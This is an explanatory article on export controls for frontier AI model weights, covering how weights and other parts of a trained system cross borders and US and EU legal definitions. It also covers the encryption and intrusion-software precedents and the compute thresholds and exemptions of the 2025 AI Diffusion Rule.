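# Export controls on frontier AI model weights and trained systems

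## What crosses a border when a trained model is transferred

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. States have long applied them to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the dual-use rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), written and administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI). BIS issued the first control on trained models in January 2025, but the next administration declined to enforce it. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, five months after the Commerce Department restricted two models of the company Anthropic by letter.

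All of these measures presuppose that an item moves from one place to another. A crate of chips does, but a trained model does only sometimes, because a person abroad can use it without any file leaving the developer's building.

### Weights, and the rest of a trained system

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of arithmetic operations on the user's input. Developers first design the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, and write it as code. Before training, the program's outputs are close to meaningless. During training, developers feed large quantities of data through the program while an optimization algorithm adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how heavily each operation counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, calls these numbers "parameters"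 and defines a parameter as any value that a model learns during training. A single layer that connects every one of 10,000 inputs to every one of 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, and a large model has many layers.

The agency singled out weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, but producing a leading model's weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards against dangerous uses more easily than an ordinary customer can.

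A trained system has other parts, though, and a rule about weights does not automatically reach them:

- Source code is the human-readable text of the programs that train and run the model. Object code is the same program in the compiled form that a machine executes.
- Checkpoints are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. A late checkpoint is nearly the finished model.
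- Training methods are the knowledge of how to choose data, set up a run and correct its failures. Some of this sits in documents and some only in the heads of staff. BIS itself credited closed developers' unpublished methods with getting more capability out of the same computing power.
- The running service consists of the weights loaded onto servers, with accounts, filters and monitoring around them. Customers see the answers and nothing else.

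US law sorts intangible items into software and technology, which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Weights don't fit neatly into either category, because they are not a manual and programmers cannot read them as instructions. BIS listed them under 4E091 on its control list, where the letter E marks technology. This classification matters because the rules on foreign employees cover technology and source code but not object code. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology before June 2026.

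### The transfer time of a file and of a crate

If a developer stores a model with one trillion parameters at one byte per parameter, the file is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can transfer it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, also a common format, the transfer takes about 27 minutes. On a 1-gigabit-per-second line, the one-byte version takes about two and a quarter hours. Real connections run below their rated speed, but the transfer still takes minutes to hours. A terabyte also fits on a drive that a traveler can carry in a pocket.

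A shipment of chips has a carrier, a port and a customs declaration, and an officer can open the crate. Rules for goods rely on the days a shipment spends in transit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) established that an exporter may not complete a shipment already under way once the agency has told it that the transaction needs a license under certain end-use controls. Transition periods also allow for transit time. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, goods aboard a carrier on May 15, 2025 had until June 16 to arrive on the old terms, and the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a similar 30-day allowance in the chip rule of November 2026. A 13-minute file transfer will normally finish before any official hears of it, which leaves almost no time for a stop order.

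Copying matters at least as much as speed, because the holder of a weights file, unlike the holder of a chip, can pass it on and still keep it. BIS argued that a single diversion could therefore put a model permanently beyond control. This seems right, although the recipient still needs suitable hardware to run such a large model at a useful speed, which is one reason BIS controlled chips and weights together. Copying also makes the border a poor place to inspect, so controls on weights have to work before the transfer, through duties on whoever holds the file.

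### The terms of export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers, among other things, any actual shipment or transmission out of the United States by any means, including an upload. Under the bureau's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, a *reexport* occurs when someone sends an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. US jurisdiction follows the item, so a laboratory in France that received controlled weights from California might need US permission to forward them to Brazil. The bureau's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) covers a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the item does not move.

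A *deemed export* is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release to include letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, as well as conversation and correspondence about it. Sharing a password can also count if it gives access to the controlled material. The rule does not cover permanent residents of the United States or people with certain protected immigration statuses, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*.

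A *license* is the government's permission for a particular transaction, and the exporter must apply for it. BIS often announces in advance a "presumption of approval" or a "presumption of denial", which indicates how it is likely to decide. A *license exception* is a standing permission that lets anyone who meets its conditions proceed without applying. Those conditions can be demanding, and for weights in 2025 they included specific security measures by the recipient.

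The *published exclusion*, by contrast, takes technology or software out of the EAR altogether once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it further (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). Posting it on an open website is enough. BIS has made two exceptions, for some encryption software and for computer files that let a machine produce firearms or their frames and receivers. Both remain controlled even when anyone can download them, so publication exempts most other files only because regulators chose that rule.

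### Six routes to a foreign user

A foreign user can obtain a model, or the use of it, by six routes. They differ in what physically changes place.

| Route | What moves | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the file | A complete copy of the weights | The sender's own copy |
| Hosting on a foreign server | A complete copy, onto hardware abroad | The developer's control of that copy, while security holds |
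| Access through an API | Prompts in one direction, answers in the other | Weights, code and methods |
| Access by a foreign employee at home | Knowledge, or the means to open files | Every file, inside the country |
| Sale of the company | Ownership, and with it the power to decide about the files | Files, servers and staff, at first |
| Open publication | A copy to everyone who downloads it | The original, but no control over the copies |

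Sending the model file abroad and hosting it there are both clear cases of export, because each puts a copy in another country and the basic definition of an export does not depend on who owns the receiving server. A customer who receives the file can do anything with it, whereas a developer that hosts its own model abroad gives customers only answers, but faces risks from thieves, careless contractors and perhaps the host government. In 2025, BIS accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it attached security conditions to foreign storage for recipients it trusted rather than forbidding the practice outright.

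An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. For years BIS had a settled view of such arrangements. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The service was therefore not subject to the EAR, and the provider had no duty to ask customers their nationality. However, a provider that knows its service will directly assist certain missile projects, or chemical or biological weapons work, needs a license even though it exports nothing.

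The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to foreigners who run a program on an American server without downloading it. Their data travels to the server and back, but the program stays on the server. BIS added, however, that such use might involve an export of technology. That reservation matters more for a language model than for the software of 2014, because the answer to a well-chosen question could contain controlled technical information. A rival can also use a large collection of answers to help train an imitation, a technique called distillation.

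The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict API access, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department treated remote access to two Anthropic models as a release that needed a license. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asked whether the export in such a case is the weights, the act of running the model on a prompt, or the capability itself. An API exports nothing if the export is the weights, but if it is the capability, every session with a foreign user could be subject to control.

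Whether a foreign employee in the United States receives a deemed export depends on what the employee can see, even if no files leave the country. An engineer in San Francisco may receive one by reading controlled training code. In a 2011 opinion that DeButts (2014) summarizes, however, BIS found that a foreign technician who monitors and maintains a cloud provider's servers does not thereby receive the customers' content, though access to other controlled technology or software could still need a license. Whether access to weights counts as a deemed export depends on their awkward classification, described above, because releasing object code does not count as one. BIS evidently thought that access to weights could count, since in 2025 it exempted the employees of companies from the United States and certain partner countries from the license requirement, and it would otherwise have had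 no reason to do so.

Selling a company is not generally an export in itself, because BIS treats a transfer of ownership that way only for spacecraft. A foreign buyer could therefore acquire an American developer, weights included, without an export on the day of signing. The export would come later, when the new owner copied the files abroad or gave its own foreign staff access to controlled material. Governments generally examine such purchases under separate foreign investment laws. A sale can still change what a company may receive, because several export rules depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. For example, a data center in Japan would have qualified for the 2025 license exception under a Japanese parent but not under a Chinese one.

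Open publication releases more than any other form of transfer, yet the regulations restrict it least. Anyone in any country can download the complete file, which the developer cannot recall, and the EAR's exclusion for published information then takes the file outside the regulations. Read strictly, the exclusion requires that downloaders be free to redistribute the file, so a developer that posts weights under terms forbidding redistribution has a weaker claim to the exclusion.

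### Two kinds of country list

Controls usually use a list to distinguish between destinations, and the most important feature of a list is its default for unlisted countries. Under a *restricted-country list*, or negative list, exporters can transfer models to unlisted countries freely. Under an *approved-country list*, or positive list, they need a license or must provide safeguards to do so.

According to the eCFR, the exception for mass-market software is available for all destinations except those in Country Group E:1, a short list of countries. Country Group D:5 is a separate list of countries under a US arms embargo. Its members include Afghanistan, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

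For weights, the AI Diffusion Rule used an approved list of the United States and 18 partners. Poland was on neither that list nor D:5. A Polish company could therefore receive mass-market software under the ordinary exception, but a license application to send it controlled weights would have met a presumption of denial. This was because the default for unlisted countries had changed, not because anyone had found Poland dangerous. The rule also used a restricted list, keeping its strictest treatment for D:5 and Macau.

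### Four questions for every case

Rules on models differ in so many details that their titles are a poor guide to their reach. Four questions make them comparable.

1. **What item does the rule control?** It may be the weights, the source code, a training method or the model as a whole. A control on weights alone leaves an engineer free to explain how to train a similar model, unless some other entry covers the explanation.

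2. **What act counts as a transfer?** Transmission across a border is the oldest answer. Others are disclosure to a foreigner at home, a change of user abroad and, more recently, remote use. In November 2026 BIS went further for chips and made a license depend on the computing service that a data center would later provide with them.

3. **Which recipients are free?** The type of list settles part of this. The rest depends on how the rule ties a recipient to a country, which it may do by location, citizenship or the headquarters of the ultimate parent. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company belongs to Singapore on a test of location and to China on a test of headquarters.

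4. **When does the rule bind?** The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 for some security conditions. The chip rule of November 2026 moved faster: the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts its filing for public inspection on November 16 and its entry into force on November 19. Three days leave little time to ship a rack of servers. They are enough to send a one-terabyte file more than 300 times over a single 10-gigabit line.

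## Encryption and intrusion software: earlier controls on code

The United States tried to keep other kinds of software from foreign users before it tried to do so with model weights. It first restricted encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and later restricted tools for breaking into computers. Such software is as easy to copy as weights, and some of the people who write it want to publish it.

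### Encryption as a munition

For much of its history, governments and militaries were the main users of cryptography, and US law treated strong encryption as a munition. Exporting it required a State Department license under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The main concern was that encryption would hinder interception. In a declaration quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a senior State Department official argued that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets hide information from the United States.

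In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave owners of ordinary computers strong encryption. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The US Customs Service investigated whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a license, but prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

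President Clinton moved export control of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996. *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a later government brief, says the new rules kept largely the same licensing policy as the State Department's ITAR. Commerce also defined "export" more broadly for encryption software than for other programs. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export if a foreigner could access it. Printed source code could still be exported without a license, but the same text on a floppy disk needed one, and Commerce reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan into a computer.

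### The relaxation of 2000

The government gave up most of this system on January 14, 2000. *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), allowed companies to export encryption products of any strength to private customers in almost every country once the agency had reviewed the product. "Retail" products, defined by criteria such as sales volume and distribution methods, could also go to foreign governments. The old restrictions still applied to seven states that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea.

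The bureau relaxed its rules further for source code that an author published without charging a royalty on products made from it. The code needed no review, and the author only had to send the bureau its internet address or a copy by the time of export. Posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowledge of a prohibited export, so an author was not responsible merely because someone in an embargoed country might download it.

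The January rule also deleted an old list of countries eligible for certain encryption products, since those products could now be exported anywhere. A new list of favored countries followed within the year, owing at least as much to competition between exporters as to any new judgment about which countries were safe. Companies had warned that the European Union might let its exporters ship encryption freely to selected partners, and the Bureau of Export Administration promised that American exporters would not be left at a disadvantage. In October, the bureau's second rule titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) eased exports to EU members and eight other countries, including Japan and Poland. A notice in the Federal Register (2000) describes the changes as parallel to those the EU had adopted.

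### How License Exception ENC works

The United States still requires a license to export controlled encryption items to any country except Canada, but most exporters never apply for one because License Exception ENC covers them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sorts transactions by product, destination and type of customer.

Exporters can export most ordinary products at once. They classify the products themselves and report them to BIS. The Federal Register's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced a 30-day review with this procedure for most products. More sensitive products still need a classification request, for which the exporter answers a technical questionnaire. These include equipment for large networks, source code that is not public and tools that can penetrate or disrupt networks. The exporter may proceed after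 30 days if BIS has not objected, though BIS can pause this period while it seeks more information. An encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, the base that houses the National Security Agency (NSA), also reviews the requests.

During those 30 days, the customer's country matters most. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 740* names 36 favored countries, most of them European, along with Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Turkey. A company that sells a high-capacity encrypted router would face these rules:

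| Customer | When the exporter may ship |
|---|---|
| A company in Poland | As soon as it files the classification request |
| A private bank in India | 30 days after filing, unless BIS objects |
| The Indian army | Only with a license or a similar arrangement |
| A company in Iran | ENC is not available |

ENC therefore combines a list of approved countries with a list of restricted ones, and its treatment of countries on neither list depends on the customer. The approved list mostly saves time, since private buyers in unlisted countries can still get the router. Under the 2025 rule on weights, by contrast, most unlisted countries faced a presumption of denial. ENC's location test is also generous. For this router, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC* and the regulation itself require only that the customer be located *or* headquartered in an approved country, so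 the Polish branch of a company based elsewhere would qualify.

Published encryption source code now faces even fewer conditions than it did in 2000. According to *Encryption items*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), it is outside the EAR, and only "non-standard cryptography" requires a notice. The term roughly covers methods that no recognized standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published. According to *Non-Standard Cryptography*, the Linux Foundation's guidance for open-source projects, the notice is an email to BIS and the NSA. The code's author does not have to wait for a reply.

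A similar exception for AI models would need a different test for updates. ENC requires a new request when a product's cryptographic functions change, but not for ordinary patches and new releases. That works because an engineer can tell whether a patch changes the encryption. But further training changes weights throughout a model, and developers may have to test the result to learn which abilities have changed.

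### Bernstein and Junger

While the government was relaxing these rules, two professors were challenging them in court. Both argued that requiring a license to publish source code violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in a mathematical paper, two C programs and instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a license to export any of them. He sued in February 1995. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. She later found the ITAR licensing system unconstitutional, and then the Commerce Department system that replaced it. In May 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed with her, two to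 one.

Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion rests on how people use source code. Programmers write it for one another as well as for machines, and cryptographers use it to state their methods precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating what code does, not what it expresses. Fletcher rejected this argument because it would let even "one drop" of direct functionality remove the protection that expression otherwise has.

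She then examined the license requirement as a *prior restraint*, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Courts accept such rules only under strict conditions. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government must bear the burden of justifying the restriction. The encryption rules set a 90-day limit, but it no longer applied if officials referred the case to the President. A rejected applicant could not go to court. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, and the rules gave no more specific standard.

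Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He thought source code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who export it want to encrypt messages rather than discuss the code. He thought Bernstein might have a claim about his own academic work but could not use it to overturn the whole licensing system.

In September 1999, in a further order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the court withdrew the May opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then relaxed the rules, and the judges sent the case back without rehearing it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but Patel ruled against him in 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning a sufficient legal stake to sue. The May opinion has no force as precedent, although people still cite it as if it had established that code is speech, and any other court can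 still use its arguments.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export the printed chapter of his textbook without a license, but would need one for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. A trial judge ruled against him, describing encryption source code as inherently functional. The Sixth Circuit's *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000) reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

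*Junger* stood, but it gave the government more room to regulate code than the Bernstein panel had. The judges considered what code does when they weighed the government's reasons. A restriction could survive if it served an important interest and would directly reduce harms that were real, not conjectural. The judges did not apply this test to encryption, but returned the case to the trial court because Commerce had since changed the rules.

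No appeals court ruling therefore stands on whether the government may require a license to publish source code, and the Supreme Court took up neither case.

### Whether the argument extends to weights

The reasoning in both cases fits the code that trains a model better than the weights. People write and read training code, but no one writes weights or can read a method in them directly. Specialists study weights to work out what a network has learned, but they need software to do so, and most people who download a model want to run it. Nelson's description of encryption code as a tool would suit weights even better than it suits encryption code. Even Fletcher stressed that she was not holding that all software is expressive, and her panel assumed that Commerce could write separate controls for compiled object code.

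A serious counterargument is that weights are part of a scientific publication, somewhat like a dataset, so a license requirement would restrict the exchange of results. Fletcher observed that publishing source code lets other cryptographers compile it and test the method's security. Publishing weights likewise lets others check claims about the model, which a written description alone would not allow. A university group that releases a model alongside a paper could make this argument more convincingly than a company that sells access to one.

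PGP's source code fitted into a book, but a frontier model's weights are far too large to print that way. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters, printed as two characters per parameter with 3,000 characters to a page, would fill about 1.3 million volumes of 500 pages.

A challenge to a control on weights looks weaker than Bernstein's, and a challenge to a license requirement for papers or training code looks about as strong. Even if a court protected weights, the government could still win under *Junger*, but it would need evidence of a real danger that the control would reduce. A vague licensing standard with no deadline would make the government's case harder.

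### The intrusion-software rules

In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use items, added an entry aimed at commercial spyware. Activists had found such spyware on dissidents' devices, and several governments wanted to restrict sales to repressive states. The entry defined "intrusion software" as, roughly, software that evades a computer's monitoring or protections to extract data, alter it or make the machine run instructions from outside. It controlled the systems that build, deliver and operate such software, along with the technology for developing it.

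The reference to technology caused most of the trouble. In May 2015, BIS proposed requiring a license to export these items to any country except Canada, with a presumption of denial for some products that used undisclosed software flaws. Security researchers objected that defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Someone who finds a flaw often writes a short program that exploits it and sends the program to the manufacturer as proof. Under the proposal, a researcher in Texas might have needed a license to warn a company in Germany, and a multinational might have needed one to tell its own foreign engineers about an attack in progress. A license that took weeks could have come too late in both cases, since attackers might already be using the flaw.

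BIS did not adopt the proposal. The United States went back to its Wassenaar partners, and in 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS then issued a narrower rule in October 2021, with a new license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), that allows most transfers. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the exception is unavailable for destinations in Country Groups E:1 and E:2. It also excludes most transfers to government customers in Country Group D, a wider set that includes China and Russia.

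The American rule came nearly eight years after the Wassenaar entry. BIS made the control depend heavily on who receives a tool and for what purpose, because the technical definition could not separate offensive tools from defensive ones. A model that finds software flaws presents the same difficulty, made worse because the same weights can also be used to write ordinary code.

### Wassenaar and the European Union

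Wassenaar works by consensus, so any of its 42 members can block a change to the common list. Members include the United States, Russia and most EU states, but not China. The list takes legal effect only through each member's national law, and each member decides on its own licenses, so a company refused permission in one country may find that a competitor in another gets it. Consensus can produce useful common definitions, such as the agreed treatment of mass-market encryption that the United States adopted in January 2000. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, however, adding new technologies has been difficult, and several members have introduced controls on items such as quantum computers outside the common process.

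The EU applies the Wassenaar list through Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, its law on dual-use exports, which took effect in September 2021. Under the regulation, exporting includes sending software or technology out of the EU electronically and making it available electronically to someone outside. If weights were on the list, a laboratory in Paris would need authorization to upload them to a server in Brazil or to let a partner there download them. It is less clear whether API access would count as an export.

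The United States had an entry for model weights, 4E091, but neither the Wassenaar list nor Annex I, as the European Commission revised it in 2025, has one. There is no sign that either list gained one in 2026. The Commission can amend Annex I without passing a new regulation, so a developer should check the current consolidated text before a transfer.

An unlisted model can still fall under the regulation's *catch-all clauses*, which cover items based on their use. An exporter may need authorization if the authorities tell it that an item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use must tell the authorities. A similar clause covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may serve internal repression or serious human rights violations, but it applies only to products specially designed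 for covert surveillance, so a general-purpose model would probably fall outside it. A government could use these clauses to stop a particular sale to an army, but would not get advance notice of ordinary transfers from them.

The EU also has an approved-country list in Union General Export Authorisation EU001. It permits the export of most Annex I items, except the most sensitive ones listed in a separate annex section, to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland with Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States. Exporters must register with or notify their national authority but do not apply for each transaction, and they lose the authorization if they learn of a prohibited use. If the EU added model weights to Annex I without excluding them from EU001, exporters could send them to these countries under it, while a transfer to India or South Korea would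 need another authorization. Lawmakers would have to decide whether countries chosen for their reliability with machine tools and chemicals are also suitable for weights, which can be stolen by copying a file.

### Whether the encryption controls failed

The encryption controls are usually considered a failure. PGP spread despite them, and by 1999 foreign companies were selling strong encryption products. The Los Angeles Times' *Government Is Dealt Blow on Encryption Code Restraints* reported the industry's complaint that the rules kept American firms out of a growing market while criminals and terrorists could use foreign programs. The government then abandoned most of the restrictions.

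The controls did not stop encryption entirely, but they had a considerable effect on commercial products. Software companies sold weaker "export" versions abroad throughout the 1990s, often with 40-bit keys, which a computer can find by trying about a trillion combinations. The January 2000 rule shows how common such products were, since it let companies upgrade approved 40-bit and 56-bit products to 64 bits if they certified that only the key length had changed. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so moving from 40 to 64 bits made an exhaustive search about 17 million times longer. For several years, the controls probably kept strong encryption out of many products that people used by default. How much intelligence the United States gained as a result is not public, so nobody outside the government can say whether the delay was worthwhile.

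Export controls on encryption continued to weaken security long after the rules had changed. Some web servers still supported the weakened encryption designed for export, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force modern connections to fall back on it, including those of users in the United States.

Weights would be easier to control than encryption software in one respect, because few organizations could retrain a leading model, whereas a competent programmer could rebuild an encryption program from a published description. Established companies with foreign sales and government contracts would also have good reason to comply, as software companies did in the 1990s. But PGP became uncontrollable because its author gave it away, and a developer can do the same with weights.

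## The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

One week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the United States added model weights to its export control list for the first time. The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send the weights of the largest closed models to any country, even Canada, which is exempt from US encryption controls. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so no exporter had to seek a license under it. The rule still records how BIS answered questions that any later control on weights must settle, including which models are powerful enough to need a license.

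### Which models needed a license

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the parameters of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. An exporter could work out whether a model fell under it in four steps:

1. **Has the developer published the weights?** If so, the entry did not apply, however large the model.
2. **How many operations did training take?** Below 10²⁶, the entry did not apply.
3. **Did the developer start from someone else's published weights?** If so, the entry did not apply as long as the further training stayed under a limit.
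4. **Did training take fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model?** If so, BIS treated the model as behind the open frontier and the entry did not apply.

If none of the four steps exempted a model, exporting it to any destination required a license. So did reexporting it or transferring it within a foreign country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not restrict open-weight models, partly because restrictions would have achieved little. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also cited their benefits to small research groups, which use them to study safety, and to small companies, which had built many of the leading translation applications on them. It described this as a judgment "for now" and said the government would keep watching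 for heightened risks.

### How to count operations

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition. BIS explained the count with a one-layer model in which every input connects to every output. If the layer has *N* weights, running one item of data through it takes *N* multiplications and *N* additions, or 2*N* operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and takes another 4*N* operations. Training on one item therefore takes 6*N* operations, and training on *D* items takes 6*ND*.

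For a language model, an item is a *token*, a word or part of a word. A model with one trillion weights would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a closed model trained with the same number would have needed no license.

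The count of training operations included fine-tuning and any other later training, but not collecting and curating data. Chip efficiency did not affect the count, because it measured the arithmetic required for training rather than the hours a data center spent on it.

BIS made an exception for synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model. Without the exception, a developer could have kept a model under the threshold by training it on the output of a much larger model. The exception applied when more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model. The developer then had to add to the model's total the operations used to generate the data and, if the generating model was closed, all the operations used to train that model.

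Suppose a company trains a closed model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 5 × 10²⁴ to generate text with it. The company then trains a smaller model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of them on that text. The smaller model's total is 1.15 × 10²⁶, so its weights would have needed a license even though its own training took less than a third of the threshold. If the larger model had been open, the total would have been only 3.5 × 10²⁵.

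### Where the threshold came from

The figure of 10²⁶ predates the rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No model was then known to have reached that figure, and outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10²⁵. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, but other laws also use the figure, including California's 2025 act on frontier AI, as does China's draft export catalogue of October 2026.

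BIS gave two reasons for setting the export control threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It said a license requirement for smaller models would have been ineffective, because developers already stored them all over the world and foreign companies offered comparable ones. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, trained with around 10²⁶ operations, to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier. BIS described models just below the threshold as already "concerning", so it based the threshold partly on where a control could still work.

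Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. BIS defended using it by arguing that, for a given architecture, more training operations generally produce a better model. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they know early whether a model will need a license. Tests of dangerous abilities would measure the concern more directly, but developers can run them only once they have a model to test. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

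### Models built on published weights

Many companies start from an open-weight model and train it further. BIS did not want to require a license for ordinary fine-tuning. It therefore exempted closed models built on published weights unless the further training exceeded a limit (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a reference number, whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry itself, which had legal force, gives 2.5 × 10²⁵.

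The reference number was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one using the most efficient published methods, not the compute used to train the particular base model. The 25 percent figure mattered only when the reference number was above 10²⁶, because below that a quarter of it is less than 2.5 × 10²⁵.

The following table assumes that the published base model took exactly the reference number of operations to train.

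| Reference number | Limit on further training | 1.5 × 10²⁵ more | 3 × 10²⁵ more | 6 × 10²⁵ more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Free | License | License |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Free | Free | License |

As published models improved, the limit would have risen, and developers could have done more private training on top of them without a license.

### Closed models behind the open frontier

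The last exclusion used the same reference number and covered closed models trained with fewer operations. BIS reasoned that nobody who wants to misuse a model would bother to steal one weaker than a model anyone can download. An exporter could rely on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or could ask BIS to classify the model. To give companies some certainty, BIS specified that the reference number should not fall when training methods improved.

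BIS wanted to exempt closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, but the entry compared the number of operations used to train them. DeepSeek's R1 showed the difference a week after the rule took effect. The Chinese company published the model's weights on January 20, 2025, and R1 rivaled leading American models on several tests of reasoning. It was built on an earlier DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* formula, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-thirtieth of the threshold.

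On a literal reading of the rule, a model as efficient as R1 would not have freed any other model from the license requirement. Published methods could match R1 with few operations, so the reference number could have stayed far below 10²⁶. An American company would still have needed a license to export a closed model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and performed worse than R1. BIS could perhaps have corrected this by setting a generous reference number in its guidance, but the rule never reached the point where anyone needed BIS to do so.

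### Models trained abroad

Requiring licenses only for weights produced in the United States would have given developers a reason to train models elsewhere. BIS therefore used a *foreign direct product rule*, which extends US jurisdiction to items made abroad with US-controlled technology or equipment. Under the new rule, closed weights above the threshold were subject to the EAR if a developer had produced them abroad using advanced chips or servers that were also subject to the EAR.

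Under the rule, a French laboratory that trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips in a Swedish data center would have needed a US license to send the weights to a Brazilian company, even if no American had worked on the model and no file had entered the United States. BIS would probably have refused the license. The laboratory could not have avoided the requirement by slightly retraining the model on uncontrolled hardware or compressing it, because BIS specified that later modifications did not take a model outside the rule.

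The provision had a broad reach because few developers could avoid chips that depended on US technology. BIS found that many foreign organizations training or planning to train advanced models used such chips. It is less certain that the United States could have enforced the provision. Customs services can find chips, but nothing in a weights file shows which chips produced it, so BIS would have depended on foreign companies' records or on someone reporting violations. Laboratories that relied on future shipments of American chips would still have had good reason to comply.

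### The eighteen destinations and License Exception AIA

BIS eased the worldwide requirement with License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only license exception available for weights. It depended on a list of the United States and 18 other destinations: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Those 18 are half the number of countries that receive the most favorable treatment under the encryption exception (36).

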